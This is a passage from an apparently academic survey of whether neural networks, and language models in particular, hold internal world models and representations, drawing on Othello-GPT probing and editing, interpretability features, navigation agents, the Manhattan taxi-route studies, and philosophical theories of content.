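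Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 games between expert players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves, then tested each on games it had not seen. The top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time for the version trained on expert games and only 0.01 percent for the version trained on random games, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check for memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. In games with that opening, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time. Some positions in these games can also arise from other openings, but the sequences of moves leading to them were all new to the network.

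Probes could read the board from the network's activation vectors. The best probe with a hidden layer got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent when the network had random weights. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues then used the probe to edit the board. Starting from the network's own vector, they moved it step by step in the direction that brought the probe's reading closer to the board they wanted:

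h ← h − α · ∂loss/∂h

This kind of edit resembles training a network, except that it changes a state instead of the weights. A single edit often didn't last. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably because it could still use states the researchers had not edited. They got the best results by repeating the edit in five successive layers.

Suppose that part of a row reads black, white, empty, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the experimenter edits the network's state so that it encodes the middle disc as black, the network should stop predicting that move, unless another line makes it legal. The moves in the input are unchanged and still put a white disc there.

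In each of 1,000 test cases, the researchers changed one disc and compared the network's top N moves with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board. They counted as errors each illegal move in the top N and each legal move missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the network alone. Each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so a case with any mistake has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the network got at least 94 percent of the cases completely right.

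Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these with the edit, compared with 2.59 without it. This is the study's most impressive result, because the network can't have learned which moves follow such positions from examples in training.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to test which squares affect a prediction. They edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move changed. In the version trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the version trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if the network had learned something about good play.

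### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes failed for Li and colleagues because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's. These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for black-and-white probes on the same network.

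A little algebra explains the gap. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if the current player is Black and −1 if she is White. The disc is black when s × t is 1 and white when it is −1. Now suppose that a layer contains s and t, and that a linear probe computes as + bt + c, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two cases with a black disc require

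a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two cases with a white disc require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

and these give c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy all four, even though the layer contains everything needed to work out the colour.

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding one vector in each layer, with no step-by-step search. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the "mine" vector for that square. They could also erase a disc by adding a vector for "empty". This worked as well as the original method.

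| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Changing a disc, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Changing a disc after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

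Li and colleagues had changed the network's predictions while describing its states in terms that the network apparently didn't use. Their description wasn't exactly false, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black". But the case shows that an intervention can succeed under more than one description of what a state is about. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk projecting their own preconceptions onto the network.

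### One board or many local rules

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes follow-up work that compared versions of Othello-GPT with different numbers of layers. In the deeper versions, the middle layers contained a full representation of the board, and the network used it to choose moves. The shallow versions did not. A network can therefore contain information about the board that has no effect on its moves, which is why interventions are necessary.

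In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99 percent accuracy in a test they call unsupervised grounding, and learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this considerably stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work had provided. The similarity is good evidence that the board representation is not peculiar to one network, but it doesn't show that any of the networks uses these features to choose its moves.

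Other researchers doubt that the network contains a single representation of the board. According to Millière and Buckner, later studies suggest that Othello-GPT learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that work independently and sometimes conflict. One rule might be that if a certain square has just been played and its neighbour is occupied, the neighbour now belongs to the player who moved. The network combines many rules and usually gets the right result.

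Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the network doesn't always work from a complete internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board became fully correct. Simpler rules could be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those may be legal moves. Yet edits to the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions almost as reliably as in others. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, at least one of which uses the internal board.

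Local rules are compatible with representation. The network could use them to work out the state of each square, and later layers could then use the result whichever rule produced it, which would explain why the edits work. But local rules make it less natural to say that the network has a map of the whole board, since nothing would guarantee that the states of different squares fit together. Perhaps it has 64 small representations, each about one square.

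There is also some doubt about whether those states are about a board at all. A program generated the 20 million random games, so no discs were placed, and the list of moves fully determines the state of the board. A sceptic could say that the "mine" state for a square is really about the moves so far, and indicates that they belong to a certain class of sequences. The unreachable positions, which no legal sequence produces, refute this reading only when it is applied to the board as a whole. Each square on an unreachable board is in a state that some legal sequence would produce, so the sceptic can still interpret the states one square at a time. Othello-GPT is therefore very good evidence that a network can use an internal structure, but it is less helpful on whether a text-bound system can represent things outside its data.

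### Bridges, capitals and states

Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to test than models trained on Othello, because nobody can list all the correct answers. Many studies begin with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation vector down into a few directions, called features, from a very large set.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of the bridge. It responded most strongly only to that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and named it when asked which food at McDonald's has the most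 calories.

Beckmann and Queloz say, correctly, that this confirms the feature's causal role. It is weaker evidence about the feature's content, because a state that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely would produce the same behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz also mention a continuing debate about whether sparse autoencoders find features that the model uses, since some features seem to be statistical artefacts and others split one concept into several.

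Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that when a model is asked for the capital of Poland, its layers first arrive at "Poland", and a later layer adds a vector that turns this into "Warsaw". They then added such a vector while the model was processing a different country. With China, for example, the model's next word became "Beijing". The vector apparently represented something closer to "capital of" than to "Warsaw", since a vector for Warsaw would have produced "Warsaw" again.

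However, the intervention did not always work. The model may find some capitals in another way, perhaps by retrieving a memorised answer for each country. The vector may also have been a poor copy of what the model uses. In either case, the result supports a claim about many countries, not a general rule. It also leaves open Williams's question of whether the model uses relations between its vectors for countries and cities.

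In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", though the prompt never mentions Texas. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in two steps and partly relying on a shortcut.

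They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence of use than the bridge example. The model used the inserted features as the input to a further step, finding the state's capital. If they had only made the word "California" more likely, the model would have answered "California".

But the features could still stand for words rather than states. The model's training texts connect "California" and "capital" with "Sacramento", so we would expect the same answer either way. The experiment distinguishes an inference with an intermediate step from a memorised answer, but it doesn't show whether that step represents the state of Texas or the word "Texas".

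### Is an induced error a misrepresentation?

An edited Othello-GPT predicts moves as though a disc were black when the moves it received made that disc white. By Harding's criteria this counts as misrepresentation, because the altered vector makes later layers process the input as though it had a property it lacks.

One could object that the experimenters forced the state on the network. Stimulating someone's brain so that she sees a flash produces an error of a sort, but it is a poor guide to the errors that her visual system makes by itself. It would be better to begin with a mistake that nobody induced. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammar. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly chooses a plural verb. The researcher proceeds in three steps:

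1. She uses a probe to check whether the model's state for the subject reads as plural.
2. If it does, she changes the state to singular and leaves the rest of the vector as it was.
3. She checks whether the model now chooses a singular verb.

If it does, she has some evidence that the model got the verb wrong because it had misrepresented the subject. The first step is important because a strong enough push towards "singular" might correct the verb even if the original mistake happened in a later layer.

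Researchers could use the same test on a model that says the capital of Poland is Kraków. If an intermediate state reads as Warsaw and the answer is still "Kraków", the error arose later. If the state reads as Kraków and changing it corrects the answer, that state caused the error.

Millière and Buckner add that the test works only once a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness. An experimenter can use the intervention to identify which state caused the wrong verb, but not to show that the state was supposed to track whether the subject was singular or plural. Without such a standard, the experimenter has shown only that changing one value inside the network changes another.

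### Finding any algorithm in any network

Claiming that a network uses certain representations usually requires saying what it does with them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops an account of this based on causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the states and intervening on the variables have matching effects.

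Suppose a network takes three numbers and computes x × y + z, and we think a certain layer represents the product p = x × y. For the input (1, 2, 3), the product is 2 and the output is 5. For (4, 5, 6), the product is 20. We then run the network on the first input again, but replace its state for p with the one from the second input. If we are right about the layer, the output should be 20 + 3 = 23. If the network's output matches the prediction in this case and in many others, we conclude that the layer represents the product.

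Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this conclusion depends on which mappings we allow. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be mapped to any network if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. They also found mappings that perfectly matched an algorithm for a task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

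In the example with three numbers, this can happen if the layer only stores the inputs and a later layer does all the arithmetic. A complicated mapping can multiply the first two stored numbers and use the result as the layer's value for p. To change p from 2 to 20, it replaces the stored numbers (1, 2, 3) with (10, 2, 3). The later layer then computes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, as predicted. The layer therefore passes the test for representing the product, even though the mapping did the multiplication.

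This is a more serious version of Newman's objection, because it applies even after we have intervened. One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. A reason to do so is that the next layer computes weighted sums of a vector's entries, so anything that lies along a single direction is immediately available to it. But some real representations may not be linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit for the square of the distance between two objects. Whether the network represents distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly seems to depend on which quantity we find natural.

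Geiger and colleagues suggest that these questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. That seems right, because a mapping is more credible if it is fixed in advance and then correctly predicts the effects of interventions not used to find it. Running the same procedure on an untrained network also helps, for the same reason that control tasks help with probes. If the procedure succeeds there too, its success is due to the mapping rather than to anything the network learned in training.

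The Othello results meet these standards fairly well. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes to read boards from ordinary games, without using the effects of any edits, and then added the probes' vectors in new test positions. Adding a "mine" vector doesn't calculate which moves are legal, so the network had to work those out itself. Sutter and colleagues' proof is a good reason to distrust a match that depends on a very flexible mapping, but not to distrust every intervention.

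### Representation or causal mediator

Ramsey has long complained that researchers use "representation" too freely. Yetman quotes him as saying in 2017 that work on neural networks treats practically anything between input and output as a representation, and that this makes the theory an "utterly vacuous outlook". Ramsey had earlier required a representation to play a distinctive role, as a map does when it stands in for the territory.

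Krakauer and Ramsey criticize experiments in a similar way, arguing that the term "causal mediator" would explain as much as "representation". According to Sprevak and Fallon, the targets of this argument include *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*.

Applied to Othello-GPT, the objection is that we can describe everything that happened without mentioning content. Adding a certain vector made some moves more likely and others less likely, and on this view there is no need to say that the vector represents a disc.

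One answer is that the content let the researchers predict which moves would change. A list of causes and effects would need a separate entry for each square in each position, and it wouldn't cover positions that nobody had tested. "This vector means that the disc is mine", together with the rules of Othello, covers every position, including boards that can't occur in a game. Yetman similarly defends representations on the grounds that they give a single explanation of behaviour that stays the same across many conditions.

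Krakauer and Ramsey could accept most of this. A causal mediator may correlate with the colour of a disc, and an explanation may mention that correlation and the rules of the game. But such an explanation leaves out that the state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that a representation, unlike a mere mediator, can misrepresent. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the network uses these states, but it shows that calling them representations requires a standard of correctness that interventions don't provide.

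*Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) offers a different defence, based on what neuroscientists do in practice. They say that a cell in the visual cortex represents an edge, and they ignore the many steps between the edge and the cell. Talk of representation gives them a way to justify focusing on the distant cause. That is a fair description of neuroscience, but it helps little with language models. The texts are the intermediate step between Warsaw and the network, and the dispute is about whether we may ignore that step.

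The philosopher Frances Egan takes a more radical position. As Mace and Roskies explain in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, she thinks that the brain really transforms physical vehicles, but that no substantive relation connects a vehicle to any one thing as what it is about. In her view, descriptions of content are an "intentional gloss" that helps researchers with their projects but doesn't describe anything further that is real.

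The Othello studies fit this view in one respect. Li and colleagues described the states in terms of black and white, Nanda and colleagues described them in terms of mine and yours, and both could predict the effects of their edits. However, evidence can make one gloss better than another, so the choice isn't just a matter of convenience. Only the second description allowed a linear probe to read the board almost perfectly, which is a fact about how the network stores the information.

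It is less clear whether evidence could show that a state represents a disc rather than a class of move sequences, or Texas rather than the word "Texas", because the interventions so far would have had the same results either way. If Egan is right, there is nothing more to find out in such cases, and we may use whichever description is more helpful. A realist about content has to name a further fact that would make one description correct.

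## Testing learned models of the world on new tasks

Researchers can change a network's internal states to find out whether it uses them for the task it learned in training. New tasks in the same domain test what else it can do with them. Two drivers might both get from the station to the hospital without a mistake, one by memorising the turns and the other by knowing how the streets connect. They usually take the same route, but if a street is closed, only the second driver can find a way round. She could also drive from the hospital to the park without ever having made that trip.

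Tolman's maze experiments relied on the same idea, and so do many current arguments about language models. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who think the models mostly interpolate, succeeding on cases similar to their training examples and failing on cases unlike them. But a single failure is weak evidence that a system has no map, as people's results in the sunburst maze showed. The second driver may get lost only because she misreads a sign. A pattern of failures is better evidence if we would expect it from memorised turns but not from a map.

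### Shortcuts in artificial navigators

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) first trained a recurrent network to track its position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, using its speed and rate of turning as inputs. During training, the researchers also supplied the correct activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells at each moment. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. In one of its layers, 129 of 512 units had developed a lattice pattern of activity like that of grid cells.

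The researchers then built this network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal. A second network controlled the agent's movements. It received the grid layer's current activity, together with the activity from the last time the agent had reached the goal. In theory, comparing the two is enough to work out where the goal is. Suppose the agent is in a corridor marked in metres, and that one group of units repeats its activity every 3 metres and another every 5. Each place then has a pair of remainders:

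agent at 4 metres: (1, 4)
goal at 11 metres: (2, 1)
difference: (1, −3), which is equivalent to (1, 2)

Among distances of up to 7 metres in either direction, only 7 metres ahead leaves the remainders 1 and 2. The two groups of units together determine the distance to the goal, though neither could distinguish all the places in the corridor by itself.

To test whether the agent used these codes, the researchers replaced the goal's code with that of a random location. The agent went straight to the new location and circled it, although it contained no goal. It did this from different starting points, which require different directions, so it must have combined the goal's code with information about its own position. This is fairly close to what Williams calls causal sensitivity. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal's code also impaired the agent more than silencing other units. DeepMind,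 where most of the team worked, reported that this also made the agent's internal measures of distance and direction less accurate.

The agent took shortcuts in mazes modelled on animal experiments, including a version of the sunburst maze. When a door opened on a more direct route, the agent used it, while comparison agents without grid-like units did not. But as with Tolman's rats, knowing the goal's direction and distance could be enough to do this. The result is good evidence that the agent had a state that represented the goal's relative position, but much weaker evidence that it had a map of how the corridors connected.

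### Where the grid pattern comes from

Banino's team trained the position-tracking network another 100 times with the same basic design and found a similar proportion of grid-like units each time. But grid-like units appeared only when the researchers used a technique such as dropout, which here silenced a random half of the layer's units at each training step.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2022. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that they tested hundreds of networks and found that most did not develop grid cells. Whether grid cells developed depended on specific design choices, including a "difference of Gaussians", which gives each simulated place cell a central peak of activity surrounded by a dip. This is a serious objection to the claim that any network that learns to track its position will develop grid cells, and so to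 using such networks to explain why brains have them. It matters less to the question of whether Banino's agent represented its goal, because the agent used its grid-like units regardless of how they arose.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews several networks that develop grid-like units under other design choices. Training a network only to encode position efficiently can produce triangular lattices, but their axes point in different directions. If the network must also track its own movements, the axes align, as they do within a group of grid cells in the brain. No one has shown that any of these networks tracks movement by the mechanism neuroscientists have proposed for the brain, which uses cells that respond to both location and heading.

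Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like activity in networks that had learned non-spatial tasks, so such activity alone does not show that a unit represents places.

### What blind agents remember

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) removed most of the cues that an animal could use instead of a map. Their agents moved through virtual copies of real houses without vision, hearing or touch. At each step, an agent received its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the goal's coordinates. It therefore didn't have to do path integration itself, but it could discover walls only by trying to move and failing.

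In houses they had never entered, the blind agents reached the goal about 95 percent of the time. Their routes were only 63 percent as efficient as the shortest possible ones. An agent using a simple rule, which was to head for the goal and follow the wall around each obstacle, was 46 percent as efficient, even though the researchers told it which way to turn. The blind agents almost never succeeded without memory, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or some 89 metres of travel.

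In one experiment, researchers let an agent find its way to a goal, then copied its memory into a second agent and gave the second agent the same trip. It did far better than it would have without the copied memory, and it skipped dead ends that the first agent had explored. It also did better on the return trip, which a plain list of the first agent's moves would not explain. Decoders could extract a rough floor plan from the memory.

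These shortcuts arose partly because the first agent's memory had not kept the detours. A second agent could skip a dead end without comparing routes, because the memory contained nothing about the dead end. These maps recorded what mattered for reaching the goal and omitted much of the house.

Another agent in the study learned in a single house with a fixed coordinate system. It succeeded on every trip there and on none in new houses. If the researchers had tested it only in the first house, it would have looked like the best navigator.

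### Learning Manhattan from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested networks whose only data about streets were sequences of symbols. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes through its 4,580 intersections. Each training example named a start and a destination, then listed compass directions, such as north, east, east. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

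By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the streets. The next turn they rated most likely was legal almost every time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activation vectors in more than 90 percent of cases. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of starting points and destinations 97 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect Four to explain why legal next moves are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the whole board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the game, nearly always makes a legal move, because a column is rarely full before the end. More demanding tests have to look several moves ahead:

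- **Same state.** Two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different streets. Whatever is possible for one from there is possible for the other, so the network should accept the same continuations for both.
- **Different states.** Two taxis are at different corners. Some series of turns is possible from one corner but not from the other, and the network should accept it only where it is possible.

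A network that treated all histories alike would pass the first test but fail the second, while one that treated every history as unique would fail the first but might pass the second.

A third test used detours. While a network was giving directions, the experimenters sometimes replaced its next turn with a random legal one that still allowed it to reach the destination, then let it continue. The first two columns of scores below are for the state tests, where 1 is perfect. The other columns show the percentage of routes that were valid when the experimenters replaced none, 1 percent, 10 percent or half of the turns.

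| Training routes | Same state | Different states | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The first two networks behaved much like the driver who has memorised the turns. They did badly on the detours, which are a fairer test than the state tests. The state tests are arguably unfair because a network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and this is scored as ignorance of the street.

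The third network is harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street plan implied by its directions. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when the network's routes required one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

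Yet this network could still find its way when the experimenters changed half of its turns. The map in the study is what someone would have to draw to fit all of the network's routes, but the network may not have derived those routes from any single map. It was apparently good at choosing its next turn from wherever it was, even though its choices weren't all consistent with each other.

The versions of Othello-GPT differed in a similar way. The one trained on random games passed the state tests and handled detours, while the one trained on championship games failed at both. Varied training data seems to help because it includes many ways of reaching the same state, and recoveries from moves no expert would make.

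Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined who sat where. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on the same-state test. A model can therefore solve these puzzles without treating equivalent situations consistently. The result is weak evidence of what language models can do now, since the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

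### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the orbit by a force that also explained many other things. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them.

They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, whose size follows Newton's law:

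F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our solar system, the researchers gave the network 1 percent of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Across five samples, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

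This comparison somewhat favors the second model. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a network that learns only from positions may have little information about it. That could explain some errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five formulas left out distance altogether, since the network's inputs determined the distance.

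The researchers also used a more general test. They gave each state of a small system an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few of the labels, and checked its predictions for new histories. A network that relies on the states should give the same label to histories that end in the same state, and should not consistently treat different states as the same. The networks did fairly well on a line with a few positions and worse as the line got longer. On Othello, a transformer with pretraining was no better at treating identical boards alike than one without it (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

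This is compatible with the experiments in which editing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its moves, because a network may use a structure for the task it was trained on without using it when it learns a new one. Yetman's map of Toronto was supposed to be useful for many trips, and these networks' internal boards seem less flexible.

The orbit model may have represented something about planets even without Newton's law. Kepler's ellipses were about planets, though he didn't know the law of gravity. The results are evidence against the network representing Newton's quantities, but they leave open whether some of its states stood for positions or the shape of an orbit.

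Small networks like this one also don't set a limit on what larger systems or longer training can achieve. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to do well on new ones. A test halfway through training would miss this improvement. The network's internal complexity often falls at the same time as it improves, as though one rule had replaced many separate memories.

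### A theorem about general agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent needs no inner model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't be entirely right for an agent that is good at enough different tasks. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
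- The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some next state never changes.
- The agent observes the complete state of the environment, and its choices involve no randomness.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these conditions, someone who only observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

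|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The error is smaller for agents that can reach longer goals.

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 percent of the time. We ask the robot either to press a left button and then open the door at most k times in 100 pushes, or to press a right button and then open it more than k times. If k is 50, a competent robot presses the right button, and if k is 90, it presses the left one. If we vary k, we find that the robot switches buttons when k is about 70. We have then learned the door's opening rate without looking inside the robot or touching the door.

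In the paper's title, "contain" therefore means that someone else could recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses this model, for instance to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although no entry in it would stand for the door. In terms of the theories of content, the theorem shows that the agent's choices carry information about the environment, but not that the agent exploits that information.

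The theorem also guarantees very little about rare events. If an action has a certain result once in a thousand tries, the maximum error in the same example is almost five times the true probability, so the agent may know nothing about that result. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. However, some agents in experiments revealed a good model without meeting the theorem's conditions. In a made-up environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered the probabilities quite accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided that the agents did well on average.

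*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The extension to random choices requires δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent can handle a much smaller variety of goals, since only goals with two alternatives are needed.

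The theorem and the taxi study are compatible. In a street network, the outcome of every turn is certain, so P is always 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions in Manhattan would determine the street plan exactly. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes fell far short of those conditions because they handled only one kind of trip well and failed after a wrong turn. To apply the theorem to a current language model, researchers would have to measure its success on a wide range of long goals in a well-defined environment and compare it with the best possible. Good scores on separate benchmarks do not establish that a model meets the theorem's conditions.

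Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the term "world model", which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls loosely defined. In the Othello studies, it means a record of the current state of the board. Richens and colleagues use it to mean knowledge of how one state leads to another. A probe of the taxi networks could usually recover the taxi's location, but the networks' directions didn't fit any possible street plan. They therefore had something like a record of the current state without consistent knowledge of how one state leads to another.

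### Does a patchy map still represent?

People's mental maps are inaccurate too. In 1978 Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, presumably because California is mostly west of Nevada, although Reno is further west. Rats' grid cells fire in a distorted lattice in a room shaped like a trapezium. Nobody concludes from this that people have no thoughts about San Diego or that grid cells have nothing to do with location. Representations can be wrong, so errors alone don't show that something isn't a representation.

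Human judgements of distance can contradict each other, as the taxi network's directions do. People often judge the distance from an ordinary building to a famous landmark to be shorter than the distance back, and no map could show both. This counts against defending a stricter standard on the grounds that a distorted map is still one map, while the network's directions are inconsistent. If inconsistency ruled out representation, much of what people know about their own cities would not count as representation either.

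It is more useful to ask how much of a system's success the accurate parts explain. By Williams's success relevance test, a map that is right about one neighbourhood can represent that neighbourhood even if the rest is wrong. Accuracy and success went together to some extent in the taxi networks, where the network that distinguished states best also handled detours best. Similarly, the Othello models that relied more on the board in the labelling test were better at learning new tasks about the board. But the networks also differed in other ways, such as their design or amount of training data, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than changing the accuracy of one network's map would be.

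The details a learned model omits can also affect what we should take it to represent. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to report the whole board, the models often got some discs wrong, but the board they reported frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This suggests that some of their states represented which symbols could come next, not where the discs were. In a system limited to text, states of this kind would represent facts about text.

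However, a blind agent also forgets parts of a house that don't help it reach its goal, and a frog's cell does not distinguish a fly from a pellet. Every representation leaves out some differences, usually those that haven't affected the system's success. We need to know what counted as success while the network was learning to decide whether a state that leaves them out is about discs or symbols.

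## What training history and contact with the world contribute

An internal state that helps a language model answer questions about Poland might track the city of Warsaw, the word "Warsaw", or what people say about Warsaw. These usually vary together, so probes and interventions rarely separate them. On Millikan's theory, a nerve cell in a frog represents food because catching food kept the frog's ancestors alive, even though the cell also responds to inedible pellets. Training is the nearest thing a language model has to such a history, so it may determine what the model's states represent.

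In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that pure language models cannot represent the objects and properties that language describes, because they perform only linguistic tasks. He thought chatbots were better candidates, because they may perform tasks that concern the world outside language. The later debate is largely about whether training can give a system limited to text tasks of that kind.

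### When the capital moves

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model trained before the move does the same. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to identify capitals, but as accurate as before if its task is to predict what people write. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we can't determine which standard applies by examining its activation vectors.

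Suppose the capital in the example moves on 1 March, the people who judge the model's answers hear about it on 1 April, and most writers have changed their usage by 1 July.

| What the state is supposed to track | When "Warsaw" becomes wrong |
|---|---|
| The capital of Poland | 1 March |
| The city that the judges believe is the capital | 1 April |
| The city that texts usually name as the capital | 1 July |

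According to Williams, which row applies depends on what stabilised the model's behaviour in training. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting its texts even where they are false, whereas human judges who rank a model's answers can rank one lower because it is false.

The model's history also affects how we should score experiments on it. In 2023 Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the models' activation vectors towards or away from the values the probes associated with the true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams objects that the experimenters scored the answers against the facts, although neither model had been fine-tuned with human feedback. For these models, success meant giving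 probable answers. The two standards probably give the same score for most cities, so the objection may not change the result much, but the experiment can't show which standard the models' states should be judged by.

### Links that run through writers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both main conditions for referential grounding. A model's states can carry information about the world, and training can select those states because they carry it.

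The information reaches the network through people, who see and use things and write the texts from which it learns. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the network to someone who can think about enriched uranium without having been near it. On this view, a language model is one more link in a chain of testimony. Its dependence on people explains how its states got their content, but does not make that content a matter of interpretation.

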